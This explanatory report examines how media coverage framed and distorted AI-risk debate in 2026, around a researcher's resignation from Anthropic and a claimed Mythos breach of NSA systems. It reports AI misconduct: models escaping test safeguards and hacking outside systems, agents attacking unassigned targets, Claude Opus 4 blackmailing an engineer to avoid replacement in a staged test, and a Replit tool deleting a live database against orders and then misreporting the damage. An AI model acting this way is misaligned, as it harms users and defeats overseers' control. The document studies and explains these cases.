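# How media campaigns and framing shape public debate about AI risk

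## The AI risk debate of September 2026 and the terms used to study it

Most people learn about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) from news reports, social media and politicians, and few read the technical work behind the warnings. Researchers in communication and political science study how many people come across a warning, whether its content changes as others repeat it, which facts its supporters and opponents stress, and what voters and governments then do. The debate of September 2026 moved unusually fast. Six days after a researcher resigned from Anthropic, the company behind the AI model Claude, the president of the United States was calling fears like the researcher's a hoax.

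### Timeline

- July 2026: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic each disclosed that AI models under test had broken into other organisations' computer systems. In the same weeks more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*.
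- 8 September: Jacob Coxon, aged 27, resigned from Anthropic and gave his reasons in a thread of seven posts on the social network X. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems reliably do what their developers intend), agreed with him in public about 80 minutes later, going by the time stamps in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026).
- 9 September: Coxon appeared on CNN. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development, according to the Associated Press report in Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).
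- 12 September: Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower AI development. PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) appeared the same afternoon.
- 13 September: Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, as the blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, records. President Donald Trump, visiting Ireland, called people who wanted to slow AI down a negative force.
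- 14 September: Trump wrote on Truth Social, his own social network, that fears of AI destroying humanity were a hoax. Vice President JD Vance and House Speaker Mike Johnson backed him, while Democrats called on Congress to act, according to Stan (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*.
- 29 September: Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, the terms listed by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Executives of SpaceX, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and Nvidia attended the White House meeting, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026).

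At the end of November, Amodei published a sequel to his essay and disclosed a training delay at Anthropic (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

### The labs and the summer's incidents

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are frontier labs, companies that train the most capable AI models. In September, OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time, Anthropic at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026). The timing gave critics a reason to suspect that talk of all-powerful AI was partly salesmanship.

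The July disclosures concerned tests of hacking ability. Straight Arrow's *Frontier AI models escaped testing safeguards as Trump weighs regulations* describes how models that should have stayed inside a closed test environment reached the internet and got into the systems of real companies. Anthropic blamed its own cases on a faulty test set-up and said none of its models had deliberately tried to escape. Both labs paused some evaluations while they added monitoring, so the question of whether labs could contain their own models was already in the news when Coxon resigned.

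### What Coxon, his colleagues and Amodei said

Coxon had spent three years working on pretraining, the first large stage of training a model, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In his opening post he wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people in nearly every field, and "self-improving" AI does the research needed to build more capable successors. He added that people who build AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that many executives say so in private while sounding calmer in the press.

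He said that OpenAI's staff had not understood how much was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to act as responsibly. In his sixth post, he wrote that a remedy might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

Coxon complained that the labs' safety work is inadequate to the pressure they are under, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, but he did not accuse either lab of faking it. In the interview reported in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but worried about what a race would push it to do later. He had been at Anthropic for only four months and left two months before his shares would have vested, so a higher Anthropic valuation would bring him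 nothing, though he still held equity in OpenAI. His thread is thin evidence of misconduct but better evidence of what people inside the labs believe, which other insiders could confirm or contradict.

Several confirmed it. Hubinger wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, posted a five-point summary in a personal capacity. He wrote that AI developers believe their technology "could cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", and that they carry on because of commercial incentives and the belief that less responsible developers would otherwise get there first. His impression was that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. Joe Benton, another Anthropic safety researcher, called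 Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Jason Wolfe of OpenAI was more guarded, saying that he found the pace terrifying but did not know his own probability for literal extinction.

Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate, and such estimates were not new. Nolan points to a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts, in which the typical respondent gave a 5 per cent chance of extinction or something similarly severe, and 10 per cent when asked specifically about humans losing control of advanced AI.

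Four days after the thread came Amodei's essay. He had seen little sense in a slowdown in 2023, he explained, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. Two developments had changed his mind. Since roughly the summer of 2026, AI had begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI, and the OpenAI incident had shown a group of AI agents attacking targets that nobody had assigned to them. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

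1. Each frontier lab gives outside evaluators continuing access, much like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek a similar understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify it.

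He also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He agreed with Coxon about the problem but proposed much less than the ban Coxon had floated. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, welcomed the point about commercial pressure but noted that Amodei's company was winning the race he described, and asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all.

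Trump rejected the premise, asking when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. He described efforts to limit AI as a "SICK conspiracy" (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026). His posts framed the warnings as a deception rather than a mistake.

### What the two sides mean by AI risk

AI risk, broadly defined, covers any possible serious harm from AI, from fraud and job losses today to a future loss of human control. Existential risk, the extreme end of that range, means human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. People who take the warnings seriously often have the whole range in mind. Amodei, for example, lists losing control of AI systems, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and serious economic disruption.

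The critics reject different claims. Trump mocked the idea that "Robots will be marching into our Cities" (RTL Today, *Truth Social posts*, 2026), which is quite different from what Amodei lists. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, the AI researcher Lambert (2026) considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, but thinks that AI-caused disasters, such as attacks on critical infrastructure, deserve a debate. He complains that people use "existential risk" to mean very different things.

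A formula helps to locate the disagreement. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, writes risk as

R = H × E × V

where H is the probability of the hazard, E (exposure) is the value of what is in danger, and V is how vulnerable that thing is to the hazard. In the case of extinction E is at least every living person. With eight billion people exposed and V set at 1, even a 1 per cent hazard comes to 80 million expected deaths, which is why believers treat small probabilities as urgent. Benthall's objection is that "AI" is too vague a name for a hazard, and that much more mundane losses are far likelier. A poll question about "the risks of AI" can therefore draw the same answer from someone worried about extinction and someone worried about a job.

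### Terms for what happens to a claim

Amplification is a rise in the attention a claim or event gets, whether or not its content changes. Coxon's first post had 115 million views on 9 September and 169 million on 13 September, though its wording had not changed.

Distortion is a change that makes a claim less accurate as people pass it on. For example, Coxon wrote that he had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic combined, and Fortune's headline on the Associated Press story changed this to "3 years of working at the lab". Distortion is independent of how widely a claim spreads, so a true claim can reach many people unchanged.

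Salience is how important people think an issue is compared with other issues, regardless of which side they take. If a voter ranked AI far below the cost of living on 7 September and close behind it on 15 September, AI's salience rose for that voter, whether they sided with Amodei or Trump.

Agenda-setting is the influence of news coverage on which issues people and politicians consider important. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell" within about 48 hours of the thread. This would be an example of agenda-setting if the coverage led him to consider AI more important, but the timing alone is not enough to establish that.

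To test whether a text changes people's opinions, researchers often use a survey experiment, in which they show different texts to randomly assigned groups and compare their answers. They might show one group Coxon's opening post, another Trump's hoax post and a third neither, then ask everyone whether the government should slow AI development. With random assignment, the groups should otherwise differ only by chance, so a difference in their answers too large to be explained by chance must come from the texts. The method's weakness is that reading one post in a questionnaire is unlike experiencing a week of headlines, rebuttals and arguments with friends.

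### Attention, opinion and policy

Commentary on the September debate often treated three separate questions as one: whether more people heard of the issue, whether they changed their minds, and whether policy changed.

There is strong evidence that the story drew attention. Besides the views of Coxon's post, Hubinger's reply had about 40 million views by 10 September, and the story reached cable news within a day. However, X counts a view when a post appears on somebody's screen, so one person can account for several, and "100 million views" is not the same as the "100 million people" in the Associated Press report.

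None of these counts measures what readers thought before or after. By 13 September Coxon's post had 790,000 likes, or roughly one for every 214 views, and many of those may have come from people who already agreed with him. Polls can also mislead. Lichtenberg cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 64 per cent of respondents said that building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, but that survey came before the thread, and other pollsters date the turn against data centres to February and March 2026. People can also dislike data centres without believing that AI could cause extinction. To show that the September coverage changed minds, a pollster would need to ask comparable samples the same question shortly before and shortly after 8 September, and have some way of ruling out the effect of other news.

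Policy means what governments require, forbid or fund, so a politician's remark is not yet policy. Sanders announced a bill, but according to paddo he was already drafting it before Coxon resigned. The accord of 29 September is a policy outcome of a kind, though *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) notes that it creates no legally binding rules. The accord's history also predates the thread. An executive order in June had called for a voluntary framework for advanced models, and in late July Trump told reporters that his administration was "looking at controls". Anthropic's promise to let in outside evaluators changes its own practice but does not bind other labs.

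## How one resignation came to dominate the news

Several researchers more senior than Coxon had left AI labs with much the same warning, but far fewer people noticed. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped to found modern AI, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely, and put the odds of an AI-driven catastrophe at 10 to 20 per cent. Jan Leike, who co-led a safety team at OpenAI, resigned in May 2024, complaining in a post that drew 6.1 million views that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril", and received about 1 million views, according to Lichtenberg. Coxon's opening post received 169 million views within five days.

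Researchers have studied sudden surges of public attention since the 1970s. They can explain fairly well how a story grows once it has started, but much less well why one event starts a surge when a similar one does not.

### Four accounts of a surge

In *Two faces of media attention*, Boydstun, Hardy and Walgrave (2014) define a media storm as a sudden surge in coverage of one item that stays high for a sustained period, in practice at least a week. The definition applies whether or not the event deserved the attention. They studied front pages of the New York Times and the Belgian daily De Standaard. Ordinary coverage of an issue alternates between long quiet stretches and short bursts. Storm coverage also starts abruptly, but then it stays high, changes slowly and focuses on a narrower set of issues. The average storm in the New York Times lasted 16 days.

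The Dutch media researcher Peter Vasterman was more interested in what drives the surge. Vasterman (1995) pointed out that a sudden rise in news about corruption or a virus may mean the problem is getting worse, but often has another cause. He later defined a media hype as a wave of news that one event sets off and newsrooms then enlarge by reacting to the coverage itself. *From Media Hype to Twitter Storm* (2018), a collection he edited, notes that people often use "hype" to dismiss coverage they consider overblown, although many such waves play an important part in political scandals and crises.

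In *Up and Down with Ecology*, the economist Anthony Downs (1972) described a five-stage cycle of public attention, which he called the issue-attention cycle. At first, a problem exists but few people care about it. The public then discovers it with alarm and wants it solved. In the third stage, people realise what a solution would cost, and in the fourth, their interest fades. Finally, the problem gets little attention for a long time, though it occasionally returns to the news. Downs based the cycle on his impression of the environmental debate and did not measure attention.

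Roger Kasperson and colleagues proposed the social amplification of risk in 1988 to explain why some hazards that experts consider minor cause great public concern, while others that experts consider serious cause little. In their framework, journalists, campaigners, officials and ordinary people all strengthen or weaken the signals about a hazard as they pass them on. The resulting concern has further effects, such as lost sales, new rules or distrust of an industry. Of the four accounts, theirs covers weakening as well as strengthening in the most detail.

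Testing each account requires a different measurement. Counting articles is enough to identify a media storm. Identifying a hype also requires a count of AI incidents, since coverage must have outgrown the events behind it. Downs's cycle requires polls over months or years. Kasperson's framework requires an expert estimate of the hazard to compare with public concern, and experts do not agree on one for extinction from AI. Hubinger puts the chance above 10 per cent within a decade, while Lambert considers it too low to discuss. The claim that the September coverage exaggerated the risk therefore depends on a disputed estimate of how large the risk is.

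### How the story grew

The story began with an exclusive Wall Street Journal interview with Coxon and his thread on X. The interview ran 18 minutes before the thread, as paddo notes, so the newspaper had prepared the story in advance.

Once a subject is in the news, editors accept related stories they would otherwise have turned down. *When it Rains, it Pours* (Litterer, Jurgens and Card, 2023) calls this a lowering of the gatekeeping threshold and lists it as one of two main mechanisms behind media storms. After Coxon's resignation, for example, Bored Panda ran *Stephen Hawking's 2014 Warning About AI Resurfaces*, although the physicist had died in 2018 and the resignation was the only new fact. NBC News reported that two more researchers had left Anthropic and Google over safety concerns. That is weaker evidence of a lower threshold, because a few earlier departures had also made national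 news.

The other mechanism is imitation between outlets. Litterer and his colleagues grouped nearly two years of online articles by the similarity of their text and found that a typical storm involved about 76 US outlets. After Coxon gave an interview to Axios, *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026) retold it in an Indian newspaper. By 11 September the story had reached celebrity news, where TMZ published *A.I. Researcher Jacob Coxon Reveals When Robots Could Wipe Out the Human Race* (2026). Readers who see the same interview in ten places may mistake it for ten sources that agree.

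Reactions to the resignation then became news themselves. Stanciuc reported Hubinger's agreement as a story in itself on the morning of 9 September. Politicians' comments led to more stories. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed a ban on "out-of-control" model development. After a few days, news outlets were also writing about the coverage. Fox News' *AI extinction warnings dominate headlines after ex-Anthropic employee's viral post* (2026) argues that the "sheer volume of coverage has fueled the sense of an impending crisis", though the article also added to that volume. Critics added to it too. Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, called the extinction claim preposterous and explained that he had not wanted to write about it, but that the story was not dying.

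Some of this coverage was of events that would be news in any week, such as a frontier lab's promise to admit outside evaluators and a president's attack on an entire field of research. Vasterman's self-reinforcing process, in which coverage prompts more coverage, fits the Hawking item and the retold interview better than it fits Amodei's essay or Trump's reply.

Coverage thinned in the second half of September. Around 17 September, the Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026) profiled him without reporting any new event. A week later, *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* (Bode, 2026) referred to the "tail end of the news cycle". That was 16 days after the thread, also the average length of a media storm in the New York Times, though Bode was giving an impression and had not measured the coverage.

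Nobody seems to have counted articles before and after 8 September. The Fox News column describes a "tidal wave" but gives no figure. *Catching Fire in the News*, a 2026 book by Amber Boydstun and three co-authors, provides a workable test for a media storm, which UC Davis' *What Is a Media Storm?* summarises. Coverage in five large US newspapers must rise by at least 150 per cent from one week to the next, reach at least 100 articles in the first week and stay high throughout that week. The September story probably meets these criteria, but confirming that would require searching the newspapers.

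### What the view counts measure

The view counts for Coxon's post are more precise than any figures available for the press. Hopkins (2026), in *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*, reported 104 million views on 9 September, less than a day after Coxon posted. The count rose to 115 million that day and to 169 million by the morning of 13 September. About two thirds of those views came in the first day or so, and the post then gained roughly 14 million a day. Litterer and his colleagues found the same pattern in news coverage, where a typical storm peaks within a few days and then declines gradually.

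These figures count displays, not readers, so although Coxon's post had 28 times as many displays as Leike's, 28 times as many people did not necessarily take in the argument. Reposts hint at how Coxon's and Sharma's audiences differed. People reposted Coxon's message 164,000 times, or about once for every 1,000 displays. They reposted Sharma's about 5,000 times in its first 48 hours, or once for every 200 displays. The most likely reason is that Sharma's post circulated among people who already cared about AI safety, whereas X showed Coxon's to a great many people who did not.

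### An experiment on what publication does

A rise in public discussion after a story is published does not prove that the story caused it. Editors choose stories they expect people to care about, so the same interest that led them to publish may also have caused the rise. King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, avoided this problem by persuading news outlets to publish on randomly chosen dates.

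The researchers recruited 48 mostly small US outlets, of which 33 took part in the main experiment. For each trial, two to five outlets agreed to write articles on a shared subject within one of 11 policy areas, such as immigration, climate or abortion. The researchers selected two consecutive weeks in which they expected similar news and randomly chose one for the outlets to publish their articles. In the other week, the outlets behaved as usual. The team ran 35 trials between October 2014 and March 2016, and compared the number of Twitter posts about the policy area in the two weeks of each trial.

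On the first day after publication, posts in the policy area rose by 19.4 per cent. Over the whole week there were 13,166 extra posts. The researchers report this as a rise of 62.7 per cent relative to an average day's volume, but relative to a full week's volume it was only about 10 per cent. The effect had faded to roughly zero by the sixth day. The increase came from more people joining in, and was much the same for Democrats and Republicans and for men and women. The balance of opinion in the posts moved by 2.3 percentage points towards the position the articles took, though people may have spoken up without having changed their minds.

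This is a large effect for a group of about three small outlets, and the random timing makes it hard to attribute to other causes. However, the experiment has limits that matter for the Coxon case. It excluded breaking news, because outlets had to be able to hold each article back for days or weeks, and the researchers favoured weeks that they expected to be quiet. They also looked at surprise stories in the New York Times, and found that discussion of water quality rose by more than 300 per cent in one day after a report on fracking and drinking water. The timing of that story was not randomised, so other causes could have contributed. The experiment counted posts and did not measure beliefs or votes. It also did not test whether discussion leads to further coverage, as Vasterman's account requires, but only whether coverage leads to discussion.

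### Why this resignation and not an earlier one

*Catching Fire in the News* matched 43 media storms with 43 similar events that had stayed small, and concluded that a storm needs three things at once: heat (a newsworthy event), fuel (a political background that makes it resonate) and oxygen (free space in the news, plus attention from politicians, celebrities or social media). In one pair, the loss of the Titan submersible with five people aboard became a storm, while the sinking of a migrant boat off Messenia in Greece, which killed hundreds in the same month, did not. Every storm rated high on all three conditions, and every smaller event was weak on at least one. However, the researchers already knew the outcomes when they rated the events, and attention from politicians is partly a result of a storm, so the model is better at describing past storms than at predicting new ones.

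Explanations of the Coxon case mostly stress one factor each. Lambert likens earlier warnings to matches on damp ground, and thinks the ground dried out during 2026 as OpenAI's models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face and OpenAI announced a breakthrough on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Lichtenberg adds public anger about data centres. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, one from each party, moved to restrict an industry they had welcomed. Garfinkle (2026), in *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream*, likewise thinks the message was old and people had finally become scared enough to believe it.

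If they are right, searches or article counts should show attention to AI warnings already rising through the summer. The July open letter is hard for them to explain. It came after the hacking incidents and its signatories included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, yet Lichtenberg lists it among the warnings that had no comparable effect. The public's mood may have been necessary for a warning to have that effect, but it was not enough in July.

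A second possible explanation is that blunt, specific warnings attract more attention than mild ones. Coxon's post spoke of AI that "could kill us all by the end of the decade", which specifies who would die and by when, whereas Leike complained about a company's priorities and the July letter asked for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Lambert also gives a more general explanation, that fear sells, but this cannot account for the difference because Sharma's and Hinton's warnings were frightening too. A researcher could test whether bluntness matters by comparing blunt and mild AI warnings from the same weeks and from equally prominent people. A better test would be for an outlet to randomly assign its readers blunt or mild headlines for the same article.

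According to paddo, the replies mattered more than the message. When earlier researchers resigned, their colleagues mostly stayed silent, but this time several confirmed the claim and the head of alignment science attached a number to it. The blog calls this a "preference cascade", a term borrowed from the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in which people begin to state a belief they held privately because others have done so. Hopkins had made a similar argument the day after the thread. An hourly record of views would help test the argument, since growth should steepen after Hubinger's reply, about 80 minutes in, if the replies drove attention. But causation can also run the other way, because colleagues have more reason to answer a post that is already widely read. The Wall Street Journal had also judged the story worth an exclusive before anyone had publicly confirmed it.

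A fourth group of writers blames the industry and a compliant press. Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, argues that ad-funded media companies repeated an unsupported claim because it drew clicks. In his later piece, he writes that the tech industry "convinced the press to hyperventilate", partly to exaggerate what its software can do and partly to pave the way for protectionist laws. Ball (2026), in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls extinction a story that the AI industry imposed, and Tenbarge (2026), in *I don't believe AI will kill us all*, sees a campaign by billionaires to profit from panic. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, argues more modestly that such warnings can also advertise the technology's power, which could be true even if everyone who gives them is sincere.

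Briefings to reporters or early promotion by company accounts would support Bode's version, in which the labs pushed the story, but the public record suggests otherwise. Anthropic issued a routine statement about its safeguards, and OpenAI declined to comment to three outlets. Coxon wrote that the fear inside the labs "is not a marketing stunt", which proves little by itself, but he also gave up shares to leave. The timing is also hard to explain as hype. AI companies already had something to gain from talk of all-powerful AI when Leike and Sharma resigned, yet those posts spread much less widely. The labs' preparations to sell shares in the autumn of 2026 could explain why the incentive was stronger in September, but they don't show that the labs acted on it. Bode's complaint about the press, which largely repeats the point that fear sells, is better supported.

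July offers the most informative comparison. The letter that month had insiders behind it and reached a public that had just read about escaped models, but it lacked a blunt claim of mass death and a single person to interview. All four were present in September. This suggests a combination of causes, though one case cannot show how much each contributed, and luck may have played a part. Lichtenberg points to research on information cascades, in which people copy what others have visibly done and an early accident, such as which accounts shared a post first, can decide what spreads. Lambert thinks nobody involved, including Coxon, knew how far the thread would travel, and he calls its launch "opportunistic media coordination" rather than a mass political campaign. True warnings can spread through cascades as easily as false ones, so the size of Coxon's audience is no reason to doubt him or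 to believe him over Hinton or Sharma.

### When accurate quotation crowds out other news

Even if every outlet had quoted Coxon word for word and made clear that he was giving an opinion, coverage on that scale would still have taken space from other subjects. Bode complained that the words "fascism", "corruption" and "deregulation" were missing from the coverage, and that the real story was the failure of US regulators. He offered no count, and the coverage may have helped closely related subjects, because a prominent story lowers the threshold for reporting similar ones. September's news also included a proposal to pause AI by law and another for outside inspection of the labs. News unrelated to AI is more likely to have lost space.

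This volume of coverage can mislead people, depending on what they infer from it. Someone who concludes that AI became more dangerous in the second week of September is mistaken, even though the reports were true, because Coxon disclosed what people in the labs believe, not a new finding about the technology. Likewise, however often outlets accurately quote Trump's "hoax" post, the repetition is not evidence that anyone exposed a fraud.

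A lack of coverage can also mislead the public. In 2002 the Boston Globe's reports on sexual abuse by Catholic priests led to intense media coverage across the United States. The coverage corrected decades of neglect, and 32 per cent of the survivors came forward that year. It did not reflect a rise in abuse, since fewer than 0.5 per cent of the alleged assaults of the preceding four decades took place in 2002. If the fears inside the labs are well founded, the public was worse informed in February, when Sharma's warning went almost unnoticed, than in September.

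When one story crowds out others, it probably harms people's knowledge more than their opinions. Anand, King and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments, reported in *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets*, with the German news site Focus Online and more than 15,000 participants, who read either true or false versions of news stories. The version they read strongly affected their factual knowledge but had almost no effect on their political attitudes or policy preferences, at least in the short term. The experiments compared true articles with false ones, so they did not directly test what happens when one story displaces others.

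Researchers could test this directly by showing some people the actual front pages from 9 to 15 September and others an edition that reported the resignation only once. They would then ask both groups whether any new evidence of danger from AI had appeared that week, and what else had happened. If the people who saw the actual front pages did worse on the first question, the coverage would have misled them about AI even though its quotations were accurate. If they did worse only on the second, it would have left them less informed about other news.

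## How accurate statements about AI turn into false ones

On 11 June 2026, a US senator repeated something a general had told him about an AI model. Ten days later, people on social media were reading that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, had confirmed that Anthropic's Mythos had breached its classified systems. The NSA had not confirmed any of this. Most people who passed the story on probably didn't invent anything. They shortened what they had heard, left out a condition or filled in a detail that seemed obvious, so each version differed only a little from the one before.

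### From a private briefing to "NSA confirms"

Mythos was Anthropic's most capable model in June 2026. It was so good at finding flaws in software that Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing. US intelligence agencies were among them and used it for red-teaming, in which authorised testers attack an organisation's systems to find weaknesses.

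General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command, told Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, about the results. The conversation was private, so the public knows Rudd's words only from Warner's memory, which may be wrong. According to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026), a US official later told Shashank Joshi, defence editor of The Economist, that Warner had misunderstood Rudd. If the official was right, the first distortion occurred before the public heard about the results.

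Warner repeated the remark at a hearing of the Senate Banking Committee. He said Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks. The committee's *AI and the American Dream* (2026) lists a trade association's lawyer and three researchers from policy institutes as the witnesses, so there was no witness from the NSA or Anthropic to correct him. Virtual Uncle's newsletter article *The NSA Didn't Say Mythos Hacked America* quotes the passage at greatest length. Warner was praising Anthropic ("thank God it was Anthropic") and arguing that the country could not rely on voluntary testing once a less ethical company had a model this powerful, but he did not mention in the sentence about the break-in that the NSA had authorised it.

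The Economist quoted Warner accurately on 14 June, in an article about the government's restrictions on Mythos. Joshi wanted to convey how powerful the model was. He later wrote on X that the result "surely depends on using Mythos alongside other tools" in very particular conditions, and that "it was a mistake not to have added caveats", as Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened* recounts. "Surely" suggests that Joshi was inferring this and had not seen a description of the test.

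The quotation attracted little notice for almost a week. Then an AI commentator and a prediction-market account shared it over the weekend of 20 and 21 June, and the name Mythos was trending within hours, according to *Mythos NSA Hack Claim Goes Viral*. Some posts carried the caption "BREAKING: NSA confirms", which turned a senator's recollection of a private conversation into an official announcement that readers would have good reason to trust more. The caption also left out that the event was an authorised test, so readers could easily picture an attack from outside.

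Joshi posted his correction on 21 June. News coverage that weekend was more careful than the posts, though not always in its headlines. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* said in its first paragraph that no government agency had publicly confirmed the claim. A second IBTimes UK article, *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*, reported that the NSA had issued no statement.

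### Errors in the corrections

Some articles that corrected the story introduced new mistakes. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached 'almost all' NSA classified systems* correctly reported that the exercise was authorised, but it gave the date of the test as 11 June, which was the date of Warner's speech. The government restricted exports of Mythos on 12 June, so the wrong date made it look as if the test had prompted the order, and the article suggested that it had. Without that date, there is much less reason to connect the two. The article also reported Joshi's guess about other tools as fact, and added that the tools were "defensive" and the conditions "simulated", neither of which he had written.

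On 23 June, two days after Joshi's correction, Natural News' *NSA and Cyber Command Systems Breached by "Mythos" in Hours, Senator Says* (2026) still reported a breach. It used the same mistaken date and described Mythos as "an entity".

Virtual Uncle erred in the opposite direction by arguing that the NSA had probably attacked replicas of its networks, which would make the result less alarming. The accounts attributed to officials describe a test of internal networks and highly sensitive government systems, and do not mention replicas.

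The most careful account was an Associated Press story of 23 June, carried by KIRO 7 as *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. An unnamed US official said that Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. Confusion between finding vulnerabilities and exploiting them could explain how Warner came to misunderstand Rudd, since "it found ways into our systems" is easy to misremember as "it broke into our systems".

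The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim, that Mythos found weaknesses in highly sensitive US government systems within hours during an authorised exercise. It is still unclear whether the model got into any of them. Even the narrower claim relies on anonymous officials, because the NSA and Anthropic declined to comment. The result is still serious. The Next Web's *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) notes that the British government's AI Security Institute judged Mythos substantially more capable at attacking computer systems than any model it had tested before. Warner's case for mandatory testing still holds, since it requires only a model that could do great damage in the wrong hands.

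### Tests reported as real events

Accounts of another Anthropic test had changed in a similar way a year earlier. In May 2025, the company released Claude Opus 4 with a system card, a long document describing the model's abilities and safety test results. In one test, the model played an assistant at a fictional company. Emails indicated that the company would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair. It did so in 84 per cent of runs in the version where the replacement was more capable and shared its values.

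The researchers had deliberately left the model little choice but to blackmail the engineer or accept replacement. According to the system card, the model preferred acceptable methods, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers, when it had more options. The 84 per cent rate of blackmail came from an artificial scenario, so it could not be used to predict how often the model would blackmail its users.

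Zeff (2025) reported the result in TechCrunch under the headline *Anthropic's new AI model turns to blackmail when engineers try to take it offline*. Zeff explained in the article that the scenario was fictional, but the headline omitted this. Someone who saw only the headline could reasonably conclude that real engineers had tried to switch off the model and received threats.

Dismissing the result as "only a test" would also be a distortion. Car crash tests are staged too, and they still show how a car behaves in a collision. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic ran similar scenarios on 16 models from several companies and found that models from all of these developers sometimes resorted to harmful behaviour such as blackmail. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55.1 per cent of cases when it wrote in its reasoning that the situation seemed real, compared with 6.5 per cent when it wrote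 that it was probably in a test. A model's written reasoning is an imperfect guide to what drives its behaviour, but these figures don't support the idea that it misbehaved because it recognised a test. Anthropic also said it had seen no evidence of such behaviour in real use. An accurate short report would include both the result and the fact that researchers had designed the situation to provoke it.

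### Machines described as people

Natural News called Mythos "an entity" that had breached the NSA, and left out the people who had pointed it at the agency's networks. News about AI often has this problem because ordinary verbs such as "decide", "refuse" and "lie" suggest that the AI has motives.

In early January 2026, several outlets reported that Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had apologised for producing sexualised images of minors. *No, Grok can't really "apologize" for posting non-consensual sexual images* (Orland, 2026) traced the apology to a user who had asked Grok for a heartfelt one. Another user had asked for a defiant non-apology and got one. Neither text was evidence of what xAI thought or planned to do. The company had meanwhile answered press enquiries with an automatic message, "Legacy Media Lies". The reports of an apology gave the impression that someone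 had taken responsibility, when nobody at the company had.

The phrase "going rogue" is harder to judge. In July 2025, an AI coding tool made by Replit deleted a customer's live database after he had told it to change nothing. Tom's Hardware reported that the tool had gone rogue, and quoted its statement that it had made "a catastrophic error in judgment". The phrase is partly accurate because the tool acted against an explicit instruction. But it also suggests rebellion, and it draws attention away from Replit's decision to let an experimental tool change live data. Replit's chief executive responded by promising to separate customers' test databases from their live ones. The tool's own account was also unreliable, since it had told the customer that he could not restore the data, which he later did.

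Avoiding all human-like words can also mislead. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had assigned to them. Calling this a "software malfunction" would hide the most important fact about it. A good report can state what people told the system to do, what access they gave it and what it did next. Readers can then see whether the system acted against its instructions, and the report doesn't need the word "rogue".

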